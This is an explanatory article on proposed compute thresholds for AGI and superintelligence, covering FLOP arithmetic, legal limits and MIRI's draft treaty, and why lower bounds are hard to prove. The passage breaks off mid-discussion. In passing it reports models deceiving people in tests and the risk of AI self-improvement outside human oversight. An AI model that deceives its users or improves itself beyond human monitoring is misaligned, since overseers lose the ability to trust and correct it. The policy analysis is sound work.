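# Compute and data thresholds for AGI and superintelligence

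## What is being counted, and what AGI and superintelligence mean

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law, a treaty or a company's policy imposes duties on the developer of an AI system or bans the training. A data threshold would do the same with the amount of text and other material the system learns from. So far lawmakers have mostly used compute thresholds to decide which developers must report to the authorities and test their models. Some people, such as the physicist Anthony Aguirre in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), want governments to go much further and put hard caps on computation so that nobody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is, roughly, an AI system that can do practically all the cognitive work a human professional can do. A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans, or human organisations, in practically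 all such work. Nobody knows how much computation or data either would take, partly because people mean different things by the two terms.

### Operations, and operations per second

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers at a fixed precision. The total number of FLOP measures how much computation a finished piece of work took, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip computes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

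*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that many AI companies have used for training, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Training the largest models of the mid-2020s took 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Aguirre estimates that all the people on Earth, each doing one calculation every five seconds without a break, would need around a billion years to do that many.

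A chip can perform up to ten times as many operations per second when it stores each number less precisely. A limit in FLOP should therefore specify the numerical precision. Aguirre suggests 16-bit numbers as the standard.

### How a model is trained, and what that costs

Most of the debate concerns large language models. A large language model is a network defined by a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers cut text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters after each batch of predictions to reduce the error. The pretraining loss is the average error on text held back from training, so lower is better. Post-training then prepares the model for use. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the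 model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Running the finished model is called inference.

For pretraining there is a simple rule of thumb:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six comes from counting. As a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust that parameter afterwards costs about twice as much again, another 4. Take a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and 10 trillion tokens of text (10^13):

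C = 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

At the A100's full speed, that is about 32,000 chip-weeks, or 10,000 chips running for a little over three weeks. Real runs take longer because chips sit idle while data moves between them. The rule is also approximate because it ignores some of the computation that relates tokens to one another. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should include only those parameters.

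Capping compute is different from capping data because, under the formula, a model half the size can be trained on twice the text with the same 6 × 10^24 FLOP. D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats, so ten trillion tokens may be ten trillion different ones or five trillion that the developer ran through twice. A cap on data would have to specify whether repeats count.

Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP for the model above. This is tiny compared with the training run, but it adds up. After 30 trillion tokens, inference has used as much compute as training did, and a hundred million users each using 10,000 tokens a day would reach that total in a month. For widely used systems, inference compute can eventually exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI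 Governance*.

The same arithmetic can help check published figures. Aguirre estimates that a model needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to keep pace with human text processing, assuming that the original GPT-4 used 560 trillion FLOP per token. At 2 FLOP per parameter, that would imply a model with 280 trillion parameters, but Aguirre puts the largest models in the trillions. The per-token figure is probably a thousand times too high.

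Sources disagree about what to include in C. The EU's AI Act counts roughly all training compute, both pretraining and post-training, and even includes the compute a developer spends on generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They found that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and developers fine-tune the same model so many times that re-measuring it would be a nuisance. But they also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. It therefore seems to me that a limit meant to stop a capability should include post-training. The 1% figure also predates the reasoning models of late 2024 and after, which relied on much more reinforcement learning.

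### Why regulators count compute at all

Compute has practical advantages over other measures. A developer can estimate it before training starts, from the size of the planned model and the amount of data. The company that rents out the chips can also check it, because it knows how long they ran, without seeing the model's design or training text. Compute also tracks cost, so a high limit exempts universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming optimistic rental prices.

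The remaining reason is that compute tracks capability, but only roughly. More compute lowers the loss quite smoothly, and lower loss tends to go with greater capability, though less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and then scores rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Even so, someone who knew only the compute and the loss would have struggled to say at what point the model could add.

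### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of jobs, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*).

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from psychology instead. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. Each ability is worth 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging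 the scores lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. A geometric mean, which is based on the product of the ten scores, would give GPT-5 zero.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Aguirre defines AGI in levels. His "weak" AGI performs tasks at an average human level, while his "full" AGI autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, which no single human can do.

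GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much depends on the choice of definition. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people may look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived.

| Definition | Does GPT-6 Astra qualify? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter: most economically valuable work | Doubtful. It scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one of multi-step business workflows |
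| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten human abilities | Unknown. Hendrycks and colleagues list scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website |
| ARC Prize: learning as efficiently as a human | On one family of puzzle games, yes. In general, not shown |
| Aguirre's weak AGI: average human level | Yes. He already counted models from 2024 |
| Aguirre's full AGI: expert level at nearly everything | No |

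ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions, where it could carry forward only its written notes. When it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, it scored 99.9%, and in one such run it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declines to call Astra AGI, because the games are closed and rule-bound in a way the world is not. That seems right, since no benchmark can test a claim as broad as "any skill".

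Better evidence would shrink some of these disagreements but not remove them. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) applied rival definitions to evidence from 2024 and 2025 and found that only a performance-based one would classify the systems of the time as AGI. He argues that the definitions measure different quantities, so more test results cannot settle which is correct. He did the scoring alone and nobody has replicated it, but the Astra episode is consistent with his argument. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that declaring AGI without first defining it muddies the debate, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

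### What counts as superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), uses the word for any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. He distinguishes three kinds:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or system.
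- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Aguirre defines superintelligence as AI that far surpasses human capabilities across all domains and outperforms collective human expertise, whether in generality, quality, speed or something else. As a bare minimum, he imagines many AGIs that coordinate superbly, each more capable than the top human expert and running at 100 times human speed. This combines all of Bostrom's kinds of superintelligence.

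These kinds of superintelligence use compute differently. Extra training might produce the quality kind, while someone who already has an AGI could pursue the speed kind with faster chips and the collective kind with more chips. Those last two routes use inference compute, so a cap on training alone would leave them open, which is presumably why Aguirre also wants caps on running models.

The border between AGI and superintelligence is blurry too. Aguirre compares his full AGI to a large collection of top human experts combined into one system. Many people would already call that superintelligence. A treaty that banned superintelligence but permitted AGI would have to specify whether such a system is allowed.

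### Two things people call a threshold

The minimum sufficient compute for a capability is the least training compute with which some method and some data would produce it, counting methods that nobody has invented yet. Nobody knows this minimum for AGI under any of the definitions above. Engineers can observe only how much compute a capability takes with the methods they have, and that amount falls as they find better ones.

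Lawmakers choose regulatory limits, and they may have good reasons to set one far from the minimum for AGI, such as wanting a safety margin or being worried about something other than AGI. The EU's 10^25 FLOP limit and the 10^26 limit in a since-revoked American executive order were set to trigger oversight, not to estimate the compute AGI needs. As Heim and Koessler point out, lowering a limit covers more dangerous models but also more harmless ones, and nobody can yet say with confidence where to set it.

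Lawmakers could instead adopt a capability threshold, which depends on what a model can do rather than on the resources used to train it. They would not have to guess how much compute is needed, but the threshold would rest on disputed definitions. For example, a ban on AGI would cover Astra under Aguirre's weak definition but not under his full one.

An upper bound on the minimum sufficient compute is an amount that is certainly enough for the capability, and a lower bound is an amount below which the capability is certainly out of reach. A cap at or above the upper bound is too loose, because a developer could stay within it and still reach the capability. Showing that a cap is tight enough requires a lower bound, which is much harder to establish.

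## Limits proposed so far, and how their numbers were chosen

The European Union, the United States, California and New York have put compute thresholds into official rules, but none of these rules bans training a model because of its size. Proposals for such bans come from researchers and a few legislators, and since November 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies have offered alternatives.

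### Rules that trigger duties

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the limit, using criteria that include the number of users and the size of the training data in tokens, which is the closest any of these rules comes to a data threshold.

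The threshold's legal purpose is to single out models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the Commission explained that 10^25 would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The threshold therefore reflects the frontier of 2023, and the Commission may change it as the technology advances.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to report how they protected it and how it did in safety tests. The limit was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, presumably because a specialised model might help someone design a pathogen even if it was trained with far fewer operations. The order also covered computing clusters that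 could perform 10^20 operations per second. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations at the time, so the general limit was aimed at the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California kept the threshold of 10^26 operations in its law SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The law applies to models trained with more than that amount, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in losses. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold and imposes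 similar duties after amendments brought it close to the Californian law.

A developer that crosses the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in Europe or 10^26 in California may still sell the model after meeting these duties. The thresholds only had to separate a few large developers from everyone else, so a rough guess at frontier training compute was good enough.

### MIRI's ban at 10^24 FLOP

A limit that is supposed to prevent superintelligence has a harder job. The most detailed attempt comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress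 towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It has three limits on training:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP for post-training, even on a model that existed before the agreement.
- Anyone who wants to train with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must declare the run and get approval first. The authorities would monitor it and could pause it.

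People could keep using older models, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The draft would also allow for exceptions, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and the parties could change the numbers later.

The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties. According to Scher and colleagues, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both were close to the frontier in 2025, and the agreement would prohibit training similar models from scratch. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars, so the ban would restrict many developers besides the biggest companies.

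MIRI's companion essay, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, explains the choice of 10^24. It starts by acknowledging that nobody knows how much compute is needed for superintelligence, an automated AI researcher, or any other major dangerous capability. Scaling laws, which predict how a model's loss falls as compute rises, don't settle the matter, partly because they assume that methods and data stay the same.

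The remaining argument for the limit is caution. A limit set too low would deprive the world of a lot of useful AI, but one set too high may let someone build a superintelligence, which MIRI believes could end humanity. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right move is to brake hard. It set the limit below the 2025 frontier because, it argues, models at that frontier might already have been close to some dangerous capabilities. AI companies had begun to admit that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI was planning for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

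MIRI's team set the limit lower still because they assumed that an agreement would take one or two years to come into force, and that better methods would meanwhile allow developers to train more capable models with 10^24 FLOP. A higher limit would be easier to enforce, because inspectors can spot a run on 100,000 chips much more easily than a run on 1,000. MIRI gave ease of enforcement little weight, although it kept the 10^22 line high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

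MIRI acknowledges in the essay that if the world adopted these numbers, "we would be taking a gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train superintelligence with the methods and data that existed before the agreement. The treaty would also ban research into better training methods, and monitors would check that approved runs used only old ones. But nobody would monitor runs below 10^22 FLOP, so someone who did secret research could still test it in one. The world would therefore also be betting that no illicit discovery makes 10^22 FLOP enough to train superintelligence.

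The rules on chips make that second bet more worrying. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s (a powerful Nvidia chip), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. MIRI calculates that such a cluster would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough that somebody might notice. At the same speed, it would reach 10^22 in about a week and 10^23 in about ten weeks. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters this small. The draft therefore relies heavily on the ban on research, which is harder to verify than a ban on large data centres.

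MIRI judged that models trained with a few times as much compute as the 10^24 limit were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. This is reasonable evidence that the limit is low enough for the methods of 2025. Scher and colleagues claimed that the agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. More than a year later, no government has adopted the agreement.

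The draft describes AGI as performing at human level across all cognitive domains and superintelligence as substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement mainly aims to prevent superintelligence, but it is also meant to stop progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system might produce superintelligence within months or a few years. A single limit therefore has to prevent both.

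### Aguirre's caps on training and on running

Aguirre would cap training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and the rate at which anyone may run an AI system at 10^20 FLOP/s. Both caps would last until an international agreement lifted them. They are part of a plan to keep companies from building systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, while letting them build powerful tools that lack at least one of those properties.

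When Aguirre published in 2025, no developer was publicly known to have used as much as 10^27 FLOP on a model. The cap would have left every existing model legal and allowed somewhat larger ones. It therefore protects against AGI only if AGI takes much more compute than the models of 2025 did, which MIRI's team was not willing to assume.

The cap on running covers the routes to superintelligence that a training cap leaves open, but it is loose by Aguirre's own figures. He estimates that an AGI needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to run at human speed, so a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow 10,000 to 100,000 AGIs at that speed, or 100 to 1,000 at 100 times human speed. A few hundred of the faster ones would come close to his bare minimum for superintelligence, if they coordinated well and each outdid the top human experts. If his estimate of the compute per token is a thousand times too high, as seems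 likely, the cap would allow a thousand times as many. The cap on running would therefore do little to stop a superintelligence once somebody had an AGI that good, and most of the protection would have to come from the cap on training.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in the US Congress that would permanently ban superintelligence. The bill uses a definition rather than a compute threshold, and that definition changed within the month. In Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition covered any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that could easily be modified to do so. A system that only matches humans is an AGI, so that version would have banned AGI too.

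The version they unveiled is narrower. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, it covers an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that has sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity. The ban's scope depends largely on which humans the courts would compare the AI with. If they chose the average person, it might apply to systems that companies already sell, since Aguirre thought some models performed at an average human level in 2024. Even if they chose the best experts, it could cover Aguirre's "full" AGI. With either comparison, "most" is a lower threshold than the "all" in MIRI's definition.

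The bill's compute number is part of a separate, temporary measure. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' summary defines as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The EU uses the same number, but crossing it there brings testing and reporting requirements instead of a pause.

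The bill also bans systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. These capability thresholds are broad. Researchers have already seen models deceive people in tests, so the bill, read strictly, could ban much of what is now on the market.

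Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. As of September, the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that it wanted a more measured approach.

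### Amodei's waiting period and OpenAI's moving limit

On 30 November 2026, two of the companies that such a law would restrain published their own ideas within hours of each other. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out five principles for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he thinks the industry should slow down enough to do the work safely.

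According to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, he would have a qualified agency set thresholds for capability, rather than cap compute, and block the training or deployment of models that passed them without matching improvements in safety. The essay gives no values for the thresholds, but it does specify a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to help develop its next frontier models, except for work on safety, and the agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement.

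Unlike a compute cap, a waiting period can be set without knowing how much compute AGI takes. But someone has to decide when a model counts as much more capable than the last one, and a waiting period slows development without setting a level at which it must stop.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for itself, which Amodei said could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström found this absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Waits of 14 days would then add 84 days in total, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add about a year to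 a year and a half. The longer delay is real, but hardly long if the safety problems are as hard as MIRI believes.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, also thinks the waits are too short. Other critics object to the capability thresholds. Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models one by one will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They think dangerous development would continue with official approval. MIRI argues that a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain it. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model, but this helps only if someone can predict the model's capabilities at that stage.

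Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal the same day. OpenAI calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI thinks the test for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

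OpenAI assumes that companies will build superintelligence and proposes limiting how far it gets ahead of people, whereas Sanders and Casar would ban it. OpenAI suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which developers calculate from pretraining loss, alongside other tests. It does not suggest at what perplexity anyone should stop, or how to place people on the same scale, which a limit "relative to people" would seem to require. Diario TI notes that the proposal also gives governments no specific role. It relies on standards that the companies would share, but a company would have reason to ignore them if it expected to win by doing so.

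### Is compute the right thing to limit?

The best-known case against compute thresholds is Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and methods let smaller models overtake larger ones. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed the following year. By the 6ND rule, Falcon took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and the small Llama about 7 × 10^23. MIRI's limit would therefore have banned Falcon but permitted the small Llama, subject to approval.

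Hooker also points out that developers can improve a model a great deal after pretraining, including by letting it compute for longer when it answers. These improvements take little or no training compute, so a limit on training compute doesn't account for them. She also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and a regulator who picks a number in advance implicitly predicts this. She prefers limits that change with the field, combined with other measures of risk.

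Heim and Koessler accept much of this but argue that compute should serve only as a first filter. Regulators can use it to identify, with little effort and before training, which models deserve a closer look, and then test those models to decide what the developer must do. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on evaluations. Regulators can have other ways to catch a dangerous model that the filter misses, such as the Commission's power to designate models below the EU limit.

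This defence works well for the EU's approach and fairly well for California's. It does not work for a ban, because no later test can clear a harmless model that crosses the line. A dangerous model below the line may also get through untested. MIRI answers Hooker differently. It concedes that compute tracks capability only roughly, but argues that it would do so better if governments also restricted research into new methods. If nobody can make training more efficient, 10^24 FLOP will produce about the same capability ten years into the treaty as on its first day. This argument is coherent, but it means that a compute cap cannot work on its own for long. Aguirre's caps would have to come down as methods improved, or they would gradually stop working.

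### What each number rests on

Most of these numbers reflect the compute used to train frontier models when the numbers were chosen, sometimes with a margin for caution. None of them comes from an estimate of the compute that AGI or superintelligence would need.

| Law or proposal | Limit | Does it separate AGI from superintelligence? | What the number rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing and reporting above 10^25 FLOP | No, it aims at neither | The frontier of 2023 |
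| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Reporting above 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | No, it aims at neither | A level just above the frontier of 2023, and apparently caution for biology |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports above 10^26 | No, they aim at neither | The same figure as the executive order |
| MIRI | Ban on training above 10^24 and on post-training above 10^23; monitoring from 10^22 | Yes, but one set of limits has to prevent both | Caution: a level below the frontier of 2025 |
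| Aguirre | Caps of 10^27 FLOP on training and 10^20 FLOP/s on running | Yes, but the same caps cover both | Apparently the frontier of 2025, with some room above it |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Permanent ban by definition; temporary pause from 10^25 | Not clearly: "exceeds" humans in "most" domains could include some AGIs | No stated reason; the same figure as the EU's |
| Amodei | Capability thresholds without values; a wait of 60 to 90 days | No | Caution about self-improvement; no compute number |
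| OpenAI | A moving limit on how far superintelligence exceeds people | It limits only superintelligence | No number yet |

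## Why an upper bound is easier to argue for than a lower one

The people who proposed these limits could not have derived them from the compute that AGI needs, partly for a logical reason. A single example can show that some amount of compute is enough for a capability, but showing that the amount is too little requires ruling out every way of using it, including those nobody has invented yet.

### Pinning down the minimum

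Write C*(K) for the minimum sufficient compute of a capability K, taken over every method and any data.

K has to be specific, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) contains a short proof of why. Suppose a system gets a score between 0 and 1 on every task, and AGI means an average score above some bar under any weighting of the tasks. One possible weighting puts all the weight on the system's worst task, so the system would have to clear the bar on every task, however obscure. A usable claim about AGI must therefore state which tasks count and how much. Each choice has its own C*, so "C*(AGI)" refers to a family of numbers that could lie orders of magnitude apart.

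"Any data" also needs a restriction. If the data could include the finished parameters of an AGI, training would amount to copying a file, and C* would be close to zero for everything. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical case in which astronomers find a derelict alien probe full of programs and humanity has to decide how large a computer to risk running them on. A developer can also train a small model on text that a large one wrote. C* is informative only if it includes the compute that machines used to make the data, as the EU's rules do for synthetic data.

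Defined this way, C*(K) is a fixed number. The compute that known methods need falls over time, but it can never drop below C*(K). People easily confuse the two. A reader of *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, a later post by the same essayist about the minimum hardware for an AGI, objected that this minimum drops rapidly over time. The essayist replied that the post's minimum was a physical constant, the least possible "no matter what technology is used", and that finding its value may be impossible.

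### One example against every method

In symbols, the two kinds of claim look alike:

C*(K) ≤ c if some method, with some data, yields K using c FLOP.

C*(K) ≥ c if every method, with all possible data, fails to yield K using less than c FLOP.

Suppose a company trained an AGI with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This would prove that C*(AGI) is at most 5 × 10^26, even if nobody understood why the training worked. No later discovery could overturn this, because a better method would only lower the bound. The example does not have to be a computer, which is why many estimates start from the human brain.

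Suppose the company trained a thousand models of that size and none of them was an AGI. This would show that a thousand combinations of method and data don't produce an AGI at that size. There are about 10^301 different programs that are only a thousand bits long, and a real training program is much longer. The failures would be evidence that the size is too small, but how strong that evidence is depends on how well a thousand attempts cover the possibilities, and nobody can judge that for methods nobody has thought of.

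### Sixty years of looking for lower bounds

Computational complexity theory, which studies how many steps a problem takes to solve, has the same asymmetry. Any algorithm gives an upper bound. The way children learn to multiply, for example, takes about n² small multiplications for two n-digit numbers. In 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that nobody could do fundamentally better. A student, Anatoly Karatsuba, did so within about a week. Take two-digit numbers:

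(10a + b)(10c + d) = 100ac + 10(ad + bc) + bd

The school method computes four products: ac, ad, bc and bd. But ad + bc equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd, so three products and a few additions are enough. By repeatedly splitting the numbers in half and using this trick each time, one can multiply two 1,000-digit numbers with roughly 57,000 small multiplications instead of a million. Others have since found even faster methods. For the lower bound, theorists can prove little more than the obvious fact that a method has to read all the digits.

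Lower bounds are generally hard to prove, as they are for multiplication. Ryan Williams, in *Some Ways of Thinking Algorithmically About Impossibility* (2017), explains that a lower bound has to cover every efficient program, including ones that nobody will ever see or run. Theorists often study circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A counting argument shows that most functions need circuits whose size grows exponentially with the length of the input, because there are far more functions than small circuits. Proving this for a particular function is much harder. When Williams wrote, nobody had ruled out that small circuits could solve every problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long just to check. The textbook by Arora and Barak (2012) describes the field as "utterly at a loss" about the limits of general circuits.

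Theorists have even proved why some of their attempted proofs fail. The best-known open question in the field, P versus NP, asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, thinks it reasonable to conjecture that they cannot, and that a proof exists. But in 1975 Baker, Gill and Solovay showed that no argument that ignores the inner workings of programs can settle the question. Such an argument would still apply if every program could consult a helper that instantly answers one kind of question, but the answer to P versus NP depends on which kind the helper answers.

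Arguments for a lower bound can also fail by assuming that progress must be visible. The computer scientist Richard Lipton, in *Bait and Switch: Why Lower Bounds Are So Hard* (2009), describes a computation that works out two quantities, neither of which seems related to the desired answer, and gets the answer by combining them in the last step. Lipton used this idea to examine a claimed proof that had stumped outside experts. The proof relied on measuring how far any algorithm must have got after a given number of steps. Arguments about AI often similarly assume that a model must reach one score, which takes at least a certain amount of compute, before it can reach the next. This describes the methods people have used, but it would be a lower bound only if every method had to pass through those scores.

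The comparison is imperfect because complexity theorists mostly study how the required resources grow as a problem gets larger, whereas C*(K) is one number for one capability. They have also made progress on lower bounds. Williams showed that even a slightly faster way of testing circuits would prove that some problems in NEXP have no small circuits. But complexity theorists start from exactly defined problems, and AGI has no exact definition, so a lower bound for it should be even harder to establish.

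### How AGI and superintelligence are ordered

A superintelligence can do everything an AGI has to do. Any training run that produces a superintelligence has therefore also produced an AGI, so

C*(AGI) ≤ C*(superintelligence)

Some results for one carry over to the other, and some do not.

| What someone shows | What follows for AGI | What follows for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| AGI needs at least c | It needs at least c | It needs at least c |
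| c is enough for AGI | c is enough | Nothing |
| Superintelligence needs at least c | Nothing | It needs at least c |
| c is enough for superintelligence | c is enough | c is enough |

If 10^26 FLOP turned out to be enough for AGI, superintelligence might still take 10^32 FLOP. It might also take no extra training, if many fast copies of the same AGI already qualify.

The thresholds also depend on how AGI and superintelligence are defined. The Sanders-Casar bill would count any AI capable of destroying humanity as superintelligence. A system that could design pathogens and do little else might qualify without being an AGI, and it might take less compute than an AGI.

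*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* applies the same reasoning to ethics. An ethical AGI, one that reliably avoids harming others, is also an AGI, so the minimum hardware for an ethical one is at least as large as the minimum for any AGI. If a government set its limit between these two minimums, people could build only unethical AGIs within it. The post concludes that lowering a limit can make the world less safe. That follows only if the ethical AGIs excluded by the lower limit would have done more good than the excluded dangerous ones would have done harm. The post acknowledges that a lower limit also makes it less likely that anyone builds an AGI at all.

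### Which bound a policy needs

A ban meant to ensure that staying within a limit L is safe needs a lower bound, because it works only if C*(K) is greater than L. MIRI's treaty is meant to stop AGI as well as superintelligence, so K has to be AGI. A proof that superintelligence needs more than 10^24 FLOP would not be enough, but a proof that AGI needs more than that would cover both.

An upper bound is enough to justify a warning. If someone showed that 10^27 FLOP is enough for AGI while companies were planning runs of that size, governments would have reason to act, even if the true minimum were a thousand times lower. The warning would be more urgent if the bound were based on a method companies already have than if it were based on the brain, which shows that some method works but not what the method is.

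The argument that AGI must be far off because today's training runs are much too small depends on a lower bound, just as a ban does. It assumes that no method could produce AGI with as little compute as those runs use.

A law that used a compute limit to permit AGI but ban superintelligence would need both an upper and a lower bound, because the limit would have to be high enough for AGI but too low for superintelligence. If AGI and superintelligence require the same minimum compute, no such limit exists.

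### Claimed proofs that AGI is out of reach

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious attempt at a lower bound in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of how people behave in different situations and may use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program of limited length that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance. They argue that no method can do this with a feasible amount of computation once the situations are as complex as real life.

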